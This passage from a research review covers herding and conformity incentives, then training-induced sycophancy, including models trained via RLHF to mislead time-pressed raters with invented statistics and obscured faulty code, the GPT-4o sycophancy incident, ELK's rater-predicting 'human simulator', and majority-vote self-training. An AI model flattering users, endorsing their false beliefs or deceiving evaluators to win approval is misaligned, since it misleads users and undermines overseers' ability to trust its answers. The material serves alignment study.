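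Banerjee's remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices. If 11 people answered blind, the twelfth could follow a majority that is right 92% of the time. The order of speaking matters too. If the first person is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, the second person no longer faces a tie when their evidence conflicts, because the first person's is slightly better. Everyone therefore copies the first answer, and the whole queue is wrong 29% of the time. In an earlier draft of their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest. For the same reason, a developer should be wary of showing annotators an expert's label or a model's suggestion before they answer.

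Asking for probabilities can prevent cascades. Suppose people can state any probability and are penalized by the square of their error. The first person with evidence for "yes" gives 70%. The second gives 84% if their own evidence agrees and 50% if it doesn't. Each answer reveals the evidence behind it, so people late in the queue become almost certain of the truth.

However, a few extra options may not be enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a case in which people can answer only 0, 50% or 100%. Someone who is 70% sure the answer is yes expects a penalty of 0.30 for choosing 100% and 0.25 for choosing 50%. So the first person chooses 50% whatever their evidence, and everyone else does the same. A "not sure" option can therefore hide information that a choice between yes and no would have revealed. With five evenly spaced options, the typical error of the eventual answer falls from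 0.5 to less than 0.2.

Prices may also reduce herding, because early buyers push the price up and make it less attractive to follow them. Romano reports in *Informational cascades in financial economics* that flexible prices seemed to keep traders from herding in experiments.

Cascades break easily. If one piece of contrary evidence as good as each person's private evidence becomes public, the next person's own evidence counts again. Bikhchandani and colleagues say that small shocks don't break conformity that rests on punishment or on a liking for conformity itself, and that this kind of conformity grows more robust the longer it lasts.

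### Rewards for matching other people

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Competitors pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average preference of all the competitors. To win, a competitor picks the faces that others are likely to pick. The others reason the same way, so everyone ends up guessing what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Similarly, Keynes wrote, it is not sensible to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months.

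Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how much evidence such a reward suppresses. In their model, everyone sees the same public estimate of some quantity and also has a private estimate. The reward for being close to the truth has weight 1 − *r*, and the reward for being close to other people's answers has weight *r*. A person's best answer is then

(1 − *r*) × their estimate of the truth + *r* × their estimate of the average answer.

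The public estimate is useful for both parts, since everyone else has seen it too. The private estimate is less useful for predicting the others. If the public estimate has precision α and the private one precision β (precision is one divided by the variance of the error), the weight people end up giving to their private evidence is

β(1 − *r*)/(α + β(1 − *r*)).

With equally precise estimates, this is 50% when *r* is 0, 33% when *r* is 0.5, and 9% when *r* is 0.9.

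Following the reasoning step by step for *r* = 0.5 shows how people get there. If everyone else gave their honest best estimate, which puts a weight of 50% on private evidence, the best response would be to use a weight of 37.5%. If everyone else worked that out and used 37.5%, the best response would be 34.4%. The next step gives 33.6%, and the sequence converges to one third.

Suppose forecasters are predicting how many votes the bill in the running example will get. A newspaper has published an estimate of 300, and one forecaster's own sources suggest 340. If the two are equally reliable, the forecaster's honest estimate is 320. The forecaster says 313 if *r* is 0.5 and about 304 if *r* is 0.9.

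Now suppose that thousands of such forecasters have private estimates scattered around the true value, 340. Their average answer will also be 320, 313 or 304, depending on *r*. The private errors cancel out in the average, but the newspaper's error doesn't, and a reward for conformity increases its influence. The answers also bunch more tightly as *r* rises, so the crowd looks more certain as it becomes less accurate.

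Even the average of the honest forecasts is 20 votes too low, because every forecaster has used the same newspaper estimate. Morris and Shin show that an organiser who cares only about the average would want people to rely mostly on their private evidence. With 100 forecasters and equally precise estimates, each forecaster would ideally give private evidence 99% of the weight. A developer who plans to average people's answers will therefore get a better result by asking each person only for their private evidence, or by correcting for the shared source afterwards.

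Better public information can make individual answers worse in this model, because people rely on it too heavily. But this happens only if *r* is above 0.5 and the public estimate is less than an eighth as precise as the private ones, so it is probably uncommon.

### Reputation and the reward for standing out

People may conform without being explicitly paid to if someone is judging their ability. Keynes thought it was worldly wisdom that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". In 1990, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein built a model of this in which two people are enough to produce herding. As Banerjee describes it, some people's evidence is informative and other people's is worthless, nobody knows which kind they have, and everyone gains by convincing an employer that they are right.

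A simpler example than their model shows why agreement can look like skill. Two analysts answer the same yes-or-no question. Each has a 50% chance of being skilled. A skilled analyst finds the right answer, while an unskilled one does no better than a coin toss. If they answer independently and agree, the probability that each is skilled rises to 60%. If they disagree, it drops to 33%. So an employer who doesn't yet know the right answer is right to think better of analysts who agree. But if the second analyst has heard the first one's answer, repeating it will impress an employer who assumes the two answers are independent. Annotators have the same incentive if a developer grades them by their agreement with one another and they can guess what the others will say.

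A carefully chosen reward for differing from the crowd can help if the developer only wants the average of people's answers. Morris and Shin show that rewarding difference leads people to put too much weight on private evidence. They also describe a two-person team, from a 1962 paper by Roy Radner, that receives an extra penalty when both members err in the same direction. If the public and private evidence are equally precise and this penalty is as large as it can usefully be, each member should give private evidence a weight of two thirds. The average of their answers is then as accurate as possible, although each individual answer is less accurate than an honest one.

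Forecasting contests usually have a cruder reward, a prize for the best score. Suppose 100 forecasters have the same evidence, which supports a 70% chance that the bill will pass, and a single prize goes to the best Brier score. If everyone says 70%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 1% chance of the prize. A forecaster who says 71% instead has a 70% chance of winning outright, because they win whenever the bill passes, and one who says 69% has a 30% chance, because they win whenever it fails. The prize removes the Brier score's usual incentive for honesty, so the forecasts will spread out even though everyone has the same evidence.

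A contrarian's forecast also depends on the crowd's. If the crowd moves from 0.6 to 0.7 without any change in the facts, someone rewarded for standing out has a reason to move too. Rewarding disagreement can therefore make forecasts follow the facts less closely, just as rewarding agreement can.

### Music Lab and its repetition with language models

The best-known experiment on herding in a large population is Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. They offered visitors to a website 48 unfamiliar songs. In each of two experiments, one group chose songs without seeing other people's choices. Eight other groups, called "worlds", saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, so Salganik and his colleagues could compare eight separate runs of the same process.

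Popularity was more unequal in the worlds with download counts, and it was harder to predict which songs would become hits. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. But a later analysis found that, as downloads accumulated, songs' popularity came to match their appeal in the independent group more closely. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two rose from 0.63 for the first half of the downloads to 0.77 for the second half. In the second experiment, it rose from 0.58 to 0.66. The correlation increased in 15 of the 16 worlds.

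Songs have no correct ranking, so Music Lab measures how far people depart from their independent judgements, not from the truth. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that social influence reduced the diversity of opinion that the "wisdom of crowds" depends on. By the formula for effective numbers, a crowd of 100 is equivalent to about 17 independent people if the correlation between their errors is 0.05, but only about 2 if seeing one another's answers raises that correlation to 0.5.

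Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026). They generated 48 new songs and gave the models only titles and lyrics. Each agent was one copy of a model with an assigned demographic profile and taste in music. It picked four titles, read those lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Every model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 168,480 agents across the 13 models. In half of the influence worlds, the agents saw recommendation counts next to randomly ordered titles (weak influence). In the other half, they saw the counts with the most recommended titles first (strong influence).

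The main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a song's share of recommendations in an influence world, *p*, and its share in the independent world, *q*:

the sum, over all songs, of *p* × log(*p*/*q*).

It is zero when the shares are the same. It is 0.37 if two songs split the recommendations evenly among independent agents but 90 to 10 in an influence world.

On average, the models diverged from their independent choices about nine times as far as people did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far as either. Models that reason in text before answering generally herded less than those that don't, and models that scored higher on a general capability index also herded less.

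Early choices had a lasting effect. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did in all 13 models under strong influence and in 12 under weak influence. Under strong influence, the average change in the correlation between popularity and appeal from the first half to the second was about zero, so the models did not reliably recover as people had.

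The comparison with people is rough because Music Lab's participants listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and recommended them. Letting agents pick 12 titles instead of four reduced the herding, though the pattern remained. The study left out the strongest models of late 2026, which may herd less if herding continues to decline with capability. But the comparison between the influence worlds and the independent world doesn't depend on the human data, and every model diverged in both conditions.

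Questions with right answers give a more direct test. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) had groups of agents, all running the same small language model, judge factual claims over several rounds while reading some of one another's messages. Fukushima set the share of agents that began with the correct answer. When it was 75%, an immediate majority vote would always have been right, but after discussion the correct side won only 28% to 45% of the time.

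Fukushima predicted from tests of single agents that groups whose members read few messages would always reach the truth. The prediction failed because the wording of each claim biased the model towards one answer before it read any messages. Reversing the wording showed that this bias depended on what the claim asserted, not on whether it was true. The calculation reproduced the results once it included each claim's bias. This was not a pure case of herding, because the discussion spread an error that all the agents shared from the start. A larger model with 70 billion parameters showed no detectable bias of this kind.

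### Herded labels and rewards for herding

A developer can train a model on labels from people who herded, or can reward the model for herding. Herded labels stay the same whatever the model answers. The developer can fix mistakes in them by collecting better labels, for instance from people who answer separately and state probabilities, and repeating the same training. Published odds used as labels are also fixed in this way.

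A reward for agreement is different because the target depends on the models' own answers. Suppose four models forecast whether the bill will pass, and each receives a penalty equal to the squared distance between its forecast and the average of the other three. If all four say 0.6, none is penalized. Then all four read the document about the committee chair, which lowers the best probability to 0.4. If only one model moves to 0.4, its penalty is 0.04, while each of the others receives a penalty of about 0.004. The models would also avoid any penalty if they all said 0.9 about every bill. Better evidence does not remove this problem, because the reward never depends on whether the bill passes.

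Adding some reward for accuracy helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. In Morris and Shin's model, when accuracy has a 10% weight in the reward, people give their private evidence only 9% of the weight in their answers. Some payment schemes can make honesty worthwhile even when the correct answer isn't known, but they need more than a simple bonus for agreement.

Both problems can occur in the same project. If a developer pays annotators for agreeing with one another, they have a reason to herd, and the model is then trained on their answers as fixed labels. Collecting more labels on the same terms would reproduce the error, so the developer first has to change what it pays annotators for.

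## Training on rater approval and the growth of sycophancy

Preference training rewards a model for writing the kind of answer raters choose. Their choices come close to telling the developer which answers have better tone and clarity, but when facts are involved, their choices also depend on whether they notice a mistake and whether they like to see a user corrected.

### From a choice to a reward

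Suppose a user writes, "Bats are birds, so where do they build their nests?" Preference training would go through four steps.

1. The model writes two answers. One suggests places where bats might nest. The other explains that bats are mammals and roost in caves and trees.
2. A rater picks the better answer.
3. The developer uses many such choices to fit the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). The developer adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.
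4. The developer trains the model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from where it started.

If 73% of raters choose the answer about nests, its score ends up one unit above the correction's. If 90% choose it, the gap is 2.2 units.

In the fourth step, the model should maximise

average reward − (1/β) × the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model.

The divergence, which Hashemi and colleagues used to compare song choices, grows here as the new model's answers become less like the old one's. A larger β, the *optimisation strength*, makes the penalty on divergence lighter. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β*r*), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

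In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this solution to work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose the original model agrees with the mistake about bats 30% of the time, agreement earns one extra unit of reward, and β is 1. Training multiplies the weight of agreement by e, raising it from 0.3 to about 0.82, while the weight of correction stays at 0.7. The trained model therefore agrees 0.82/1.52 of the time, or about 54%. If β is 2, it agrees 76% of the time.

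The effect depends heavily on how often the original model agreed. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward at β = 1 would have raised that rate to 2.7%. A model that already reliably gives factual answers produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

### When the reward favours agreement

The example is a special case of a general theorem. For any trait of an answer, training changes the trait's frequency by

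Cov(trait, e^(β*r*)) / (average of e^(β*r*)),

where both terms refer to the original model's answers. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this equals

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*.

Here *p* is the trait's original frequency, *m*₁ is the average of e^(β*r*) among answers with the trait, *m*₀ is the average among those without it, and *Z* is the overall average. In the bat example this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72/1.52, or about 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%.

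With weak optimisation, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on the *mean reward gap*, the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. Strong optimisation gives more influence to the few answers with the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −1, and the tenth is charming enough to score 5. The mean gap is −0.4, so at β = 0.1 agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29.6%. At β = 1 it rises to 87%, because charming answers now make up most of the model's output. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would expect agreement to fall.

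The reward gap comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues trace it to what they call the *mixed-pair bias statistic*, which is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, taken over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, this average equals the mean reward gap. Even if the fit is imperfect, a large enough positive average guarantees a positive gap.

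Agreeing with the user can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of being preferred. Suppose the model has one standard way of agreeing and ten equally common ways of correcting the user. Raters prefer agreement to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so clear that they prefer it to agreement 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, because the strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs the weak preference for agreement over the other nine.

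The theory also suggests subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is (1/β) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if that number is negative. In the bat example it is exactly one unit, and agreement stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing the rise. They did not test it, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

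To apply the penalty, a developer must detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer only goes along with the framing of a question. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, because penalising all agreement will discourage the model from confirming things that are true. But a developer who knows which beliefs are false already has some of the checked answers that approval was meant to replace. The penalty also does not change the original 30%.

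### Whose side the rater takes

A rater who prefers the answer about nests may know that bats are mammals but find the correction unkind. They may instead believe that bats are birds, or they may be choosing the answer they expect most other raters to choose. Changing what the user says while keeping the facts the same helps to distinguish these reasons.

| What the rater favours | Preferred answer when the user says "birds" | Preferred answer when the user says "mammals" |
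|---|---|---|
| The user's belief | Birds | Mammals |
| Their own belief, if mistaken | Birds | Birds |
| The majority's belief, if mistaken | Birds | Birds |
| The truth | Mammals | Mammals |

Raters who side with the user teach the model to tell different people different things. Raters can also reward a mistaken belief that they or the majority hold, which teaches the model to give everyone the same wrong answer, much as a consensus label with that error would. Training on approval therefore partly overlaps with training on consensus. Collecting prompts from both sides of an issue doesn't stop the model from learning to side with each user, because raters can favour agreement with the user on both sides.

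When users rate the answers to their own questions, a rater who favors their own belief also favors the user's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic than using separate raters does. Suppose people who think bats are birds choose the answer that agrees with them 90% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 20% of the time. The original model agrees 30% of the time and β is 1, as before.

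| Who rates the answers | Agreeing answer wins | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| The users who stated the belief | 90% | 79% |
| Separate raters, 30% of whom share it | 41% | 23% |
| Separate raters, 80% of whom share it | 76% | 58% |

Separating authors from raters can thus reverse the effect of training when a misconception is uncommon, but it only weakens that effect when the misconception is common. It also doesn't stop raters who know the truth from choosing the agreeing answer out of politeness.

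### How often agreement wins

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

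The correcting answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing answers had it on roughly 30% to 40%. This share was similar across reward models and question sets, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when they suggested one.

A second test checked whether the tilt predicts how optimisation changes the rate of agreement. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answers agreed more often on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The tilt had been measured on a different model's answers, so the test used new data.

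The overall effect depends on the balance between these two groups. Suppose the reward favours agreement by one unit on 35% of prompts and correction by one unit on the other 65%. With the same starting point of 30% and β = 1, agreement rises to 54% in the first group and falls to 14% in the second. The average falls to 28%, so a developer who watched only the average would think training had reduced sycophancy and miss that it had nearly doubled on about a third of prompts. In the experiment itself, by contrast, a model that had been through full preference training was more sycophantic over the whole set than its predecessor.

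Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had earlier used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected which answer raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

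The researchers then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who had not written the questions and could not look anything up also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and so unusually persuasive. Ordinary agreeing answers would probably be preferred less often.

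These results suggest that many raters choose agreement because they can't tell which answer is right. A better explanation helps them tell, and access to reference works would too, but a stricter instruction to be honest probably would not.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded how far answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user and, separately, whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

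| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users, about answers to their own prompts | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and much of the preference for agreement appeared in cases where agreeing was correct. This is evidence against the simple explanation that raters want flattery. Even so, a model trained mostly on valid claims could learn that agreement is generally rewarded, and so agree with false claims too.

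Users who rate their own conversations may favour their own side, which would explain Chatbot Arena's large gap for invalid moral claims. The evidence for this explanation is weak, though, because the datasets also differ in prompts, instructions and the models that wrote the answers. A language model did the grading, and it matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. That agreement is good, but grading errors could still affect gaps of only a few points.

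### Answers that raters cannot check

Raters can also reward a false answer simply because it convinces them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer to a question was correct, and ten minutes to judge a program. They were paid more for correct judgements, which gave them a reason to look carefully.

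| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The models had become better at defending mistakes, for instance by inventing statistics or arguing consistently for the wrong option where the earlier versions had contradicted themselves. In programming, they wrote faulty code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tend to try.

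Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. Accuracy improved, and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, since the rest of the training method could evidently improve accuracy. The programming result is only indirect evidence about approval, because the reward came from two automatic tests that stood in for a hurried reviewer. The "correct" answers to the reading questions came from three to five people who had no time limit, so that experiment compares a hurried opinion with a careful consensus. Developers who can't get resolved outcomes may still get much of the benefit by giving a panel more time.

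A similar problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025 through an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

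The checks before launch also relied heavily on approval. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The episode shows that a trial based on users' approval is poorly suited to catching a model that has learned to win approval. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it's unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

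In its first statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". One possible remedy is to collect feedback later. Suppose a user asks whether a cheap laptop will run a particular video editor, and the assistant wrongly answers that it will. The user is pleased and gives a thumbs-up, but would give a thumbs-down a week later, when the editor won't open.

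Waiting a week for every rating would be slow. *RLHS* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, proposes simulating the consequences of advice and showing them to the evaluator before they rate it. In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, training this way served users' interests better than training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied.

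The method helps only if the simulation is accurate. If the simulator also wrongly predicts that the laptop will run the editor, the evaluator sees a happy customer and rewards the mistake. *RLHS* adds that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. Sound advice also sometimes turns out badly through bad luck, and an evaluator who has seen the result may blame the advice. Still, the method addresses the problem that users give thumbs-up ratings before they can know whether the answer was any good.

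### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic, but the model may already have been sycophantic before it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, whether it endorses a user's stated opinions, and how it responds to requests for personal advice. The table gives sycophancy scores before and after preference training.

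| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Endorsing opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Scores rose by an average of 4.2 points in four of the nine cases, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which models learn from example answers. In personal advice, that stage and the ones before it had raised scores from 41–53% to 75–84%. In the pressure test, however, the pretrained models gave in most often.

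Yang and colleagues also found a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user, and confirmed that pushing the models along it could make them more sycophantic. In all three model families, the answers raters preferred lay further along this direction than the ones they rejected, so the preference data did favour sycophancy. But the fine-tuning data was about as sycophantic per example, and the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

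These findings fit the theory better than they first appear to. The covariance theorem describes the change that preference training makes, which can be an increase or a decrease. It does not explain where the original 30% came from.

These results do not rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy, for two reasons. First, all three models are small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Second, stronger models wrote much of their fine-tuning data. The stronger models had been through preference training, so the example answers they wrote may have passed their raters' preferences on to the small models. Yang and colleagues could not trace this because the stronger models' training methods are secret.

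Rewarding checked answers did not remove sycophancy either. The study's largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came in OLMo 3's final stage, which used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Checking maths answers does not reward a model for disagreeing with someone's political views. Developers who switch from approval to outcomes on questions they can check should therefore still test for sycophancy on questions they can't check.

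Sycophancy can also arise without human raters. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. They also used GRPO to train a small model, with a language model grading its responses according to written instructions. Instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than versions that suppressed those values. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to cause problems. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

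### Predicting the rater or reporting the truth

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out an argument that a more capable model would learn to predict these errors rather than outgrow them. Its example is an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI can predict in detail what will happen in the vault and what the camera will show. People watch the videos and label whether the diamond is still there. The developer uses their labels to train a *reporter*, a component that answers questions by drawing on what the AI has worked out.

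The reporter could learn to be a *direct translator*, which answers from the AI's own model of the vault, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera so that it still shows one, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is safe.

Suppose people label 10,000 videos, and in 50 of them a convincing fake deceives everyone. The translator disagrees with the labels on those 50 videos and the simulator never does, so training that rewards agreement with the labels will favour the simulator. The same holds for any rater and any subject if the rater makes mistakes the model can predict.

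That proviso matters. No simulator can foresee random slips, so only shared or otherwise predictable errors give it an advantage.

The argument also assumes that training finds whatever scores best, which it often doesn't. The strong models that Burns and colleagues trained on a weak model's labels did better than the weak model, so they can't have copied all its mistakes. Christiano and colleagues accept that a learner with a natural leaning towards honest translation would tolerate some bad labels. If 10,000 examples were enough to train it, they think an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be safe. Chatbot raters make mistakes far more often than that. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, people misjudged 31% to 43% of answers even before preference training.

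Developers could reduce the effect of raters' mistakes. They could penalise an answer only when a rater is confident that another is clearly better, which would remove the reward for copying arbitrary habits. They could train an AI critic to point out how the rater might be wrong, so that raters withhold judgement more often. If a few labels push the reporter towards simulation, developers may be able to identify those labels by their unusual influence on its answers, then discard or recheck them.

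None of this favours honesty itself. If people label every video correctly, the translator and the simulator score equally well, and they differ only on videos too confusing for people to label. Christiano and colleagues consider this tie the harder problem. One proposal was to break the tie by favouring reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, since the simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is real or the camera feed is false. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator uses that internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the explanations a person would find possible, so its answers vary without becoming more honest.

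In preference training, the corresponding strategy is to correct users where raters recognise the truth and to agree or persuade where they don't. The evidence from current models partly fits this. Reward models mostly favour corrections, but less reliably as misconceptions get harder. Sharma and colleagues also showed that a model can give a wrong answer when it is able to work out the right one. They took 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, then asked for an analysis of each poem in a prompt that named the wrong poet. The assistants frequently repeated the mistake.

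A much simpler habit of agreeing with the user would explain the poems equally well. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by asking about a misconception that raters commonly share, without stating any belief in the question. A model that has only learned to agree with the user should then answer correctly if it can, while a model that predicts its raters would still give the wrong answer.

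## Training a model on its own majority vote

Developers can also train a model without human labels by asking it the same question many times, treating its most common answer as correct, and rewarding it for giving that answer. Producing these labels takes only computing time, but when the most common answer is wrong, the model is trained on its own mistake.

### Whether models form a wise crowd

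In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters a set of yes-or-no questions. The set included 100 factual questions, 100 about whether a described situation makes sense, 100 forecasting questions about events later than the models' training data, and 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written by experts. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two randomness settings.

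The researchers combined the answers using five rules: a plain majority vote, the most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by how popular each voter expected their answer to be, and the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. None consistently did better than a single answer, and none did better than chance on the forecasts.

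Voting helped in some cases and hurt in others. One model's accuracy on the factual questions rose from 74% for a single answer to 80% for the majority. On the exam, another model's accuracy fell from 11.7% to 8.7%, as we would expect from Condorcet's theorem when voters are usually wrong. The exam is unusually hard for models because its makers discarded questions that leading models could answer. Its results are also rough, since it had only 35 questions.

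Pooling all five models didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. To test whether shared knowledge was the reason, the researchers showed models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. The answers of some pairs still had correlations of up to 0.35, so the models evidently share answering habits as well as beliefs. The models were also much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether their own answers were right.

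*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across far more models. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some of the answer keys may be mistaken. But more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and designs. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models got inflated scores, because the key contained many of their own mistakes.

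Voting does work in mathematics, though. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B-Base solved 18.5% of a set of hard problems when it answered once and 50.3% with a majority vote over 64 answers. Part of the gain comes from ignoring answers that a program can't read, which this model often produced. The vote used no outside checking, which is what Denisov-Blanch's team credit for the success of voting in mathematics. A likelier reason is that a maths problem has many possible wrong answers. If the mistakes are scattered, a correct numerical answer can win with 20% of the vote, whereas on a yes-or-no question all the wrong votes go to the same option.

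### The majority-vote reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned a model's own majority votes into a reward. The title stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers.

1. The model answers each question 64 times.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Each answer scores 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.
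4. GRPO adjusts the model, using 32 of the answers. The updated model then votes again, which produces new labels.

This method raised a 7-billion-parameter maths model's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

It is not obvious why this works so well. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, show that, on a single question, a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not the answer is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the chance of a wrong label into two parts. For a question with two possible answers, it is

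*B* + (1 − 2*B*)*V*.

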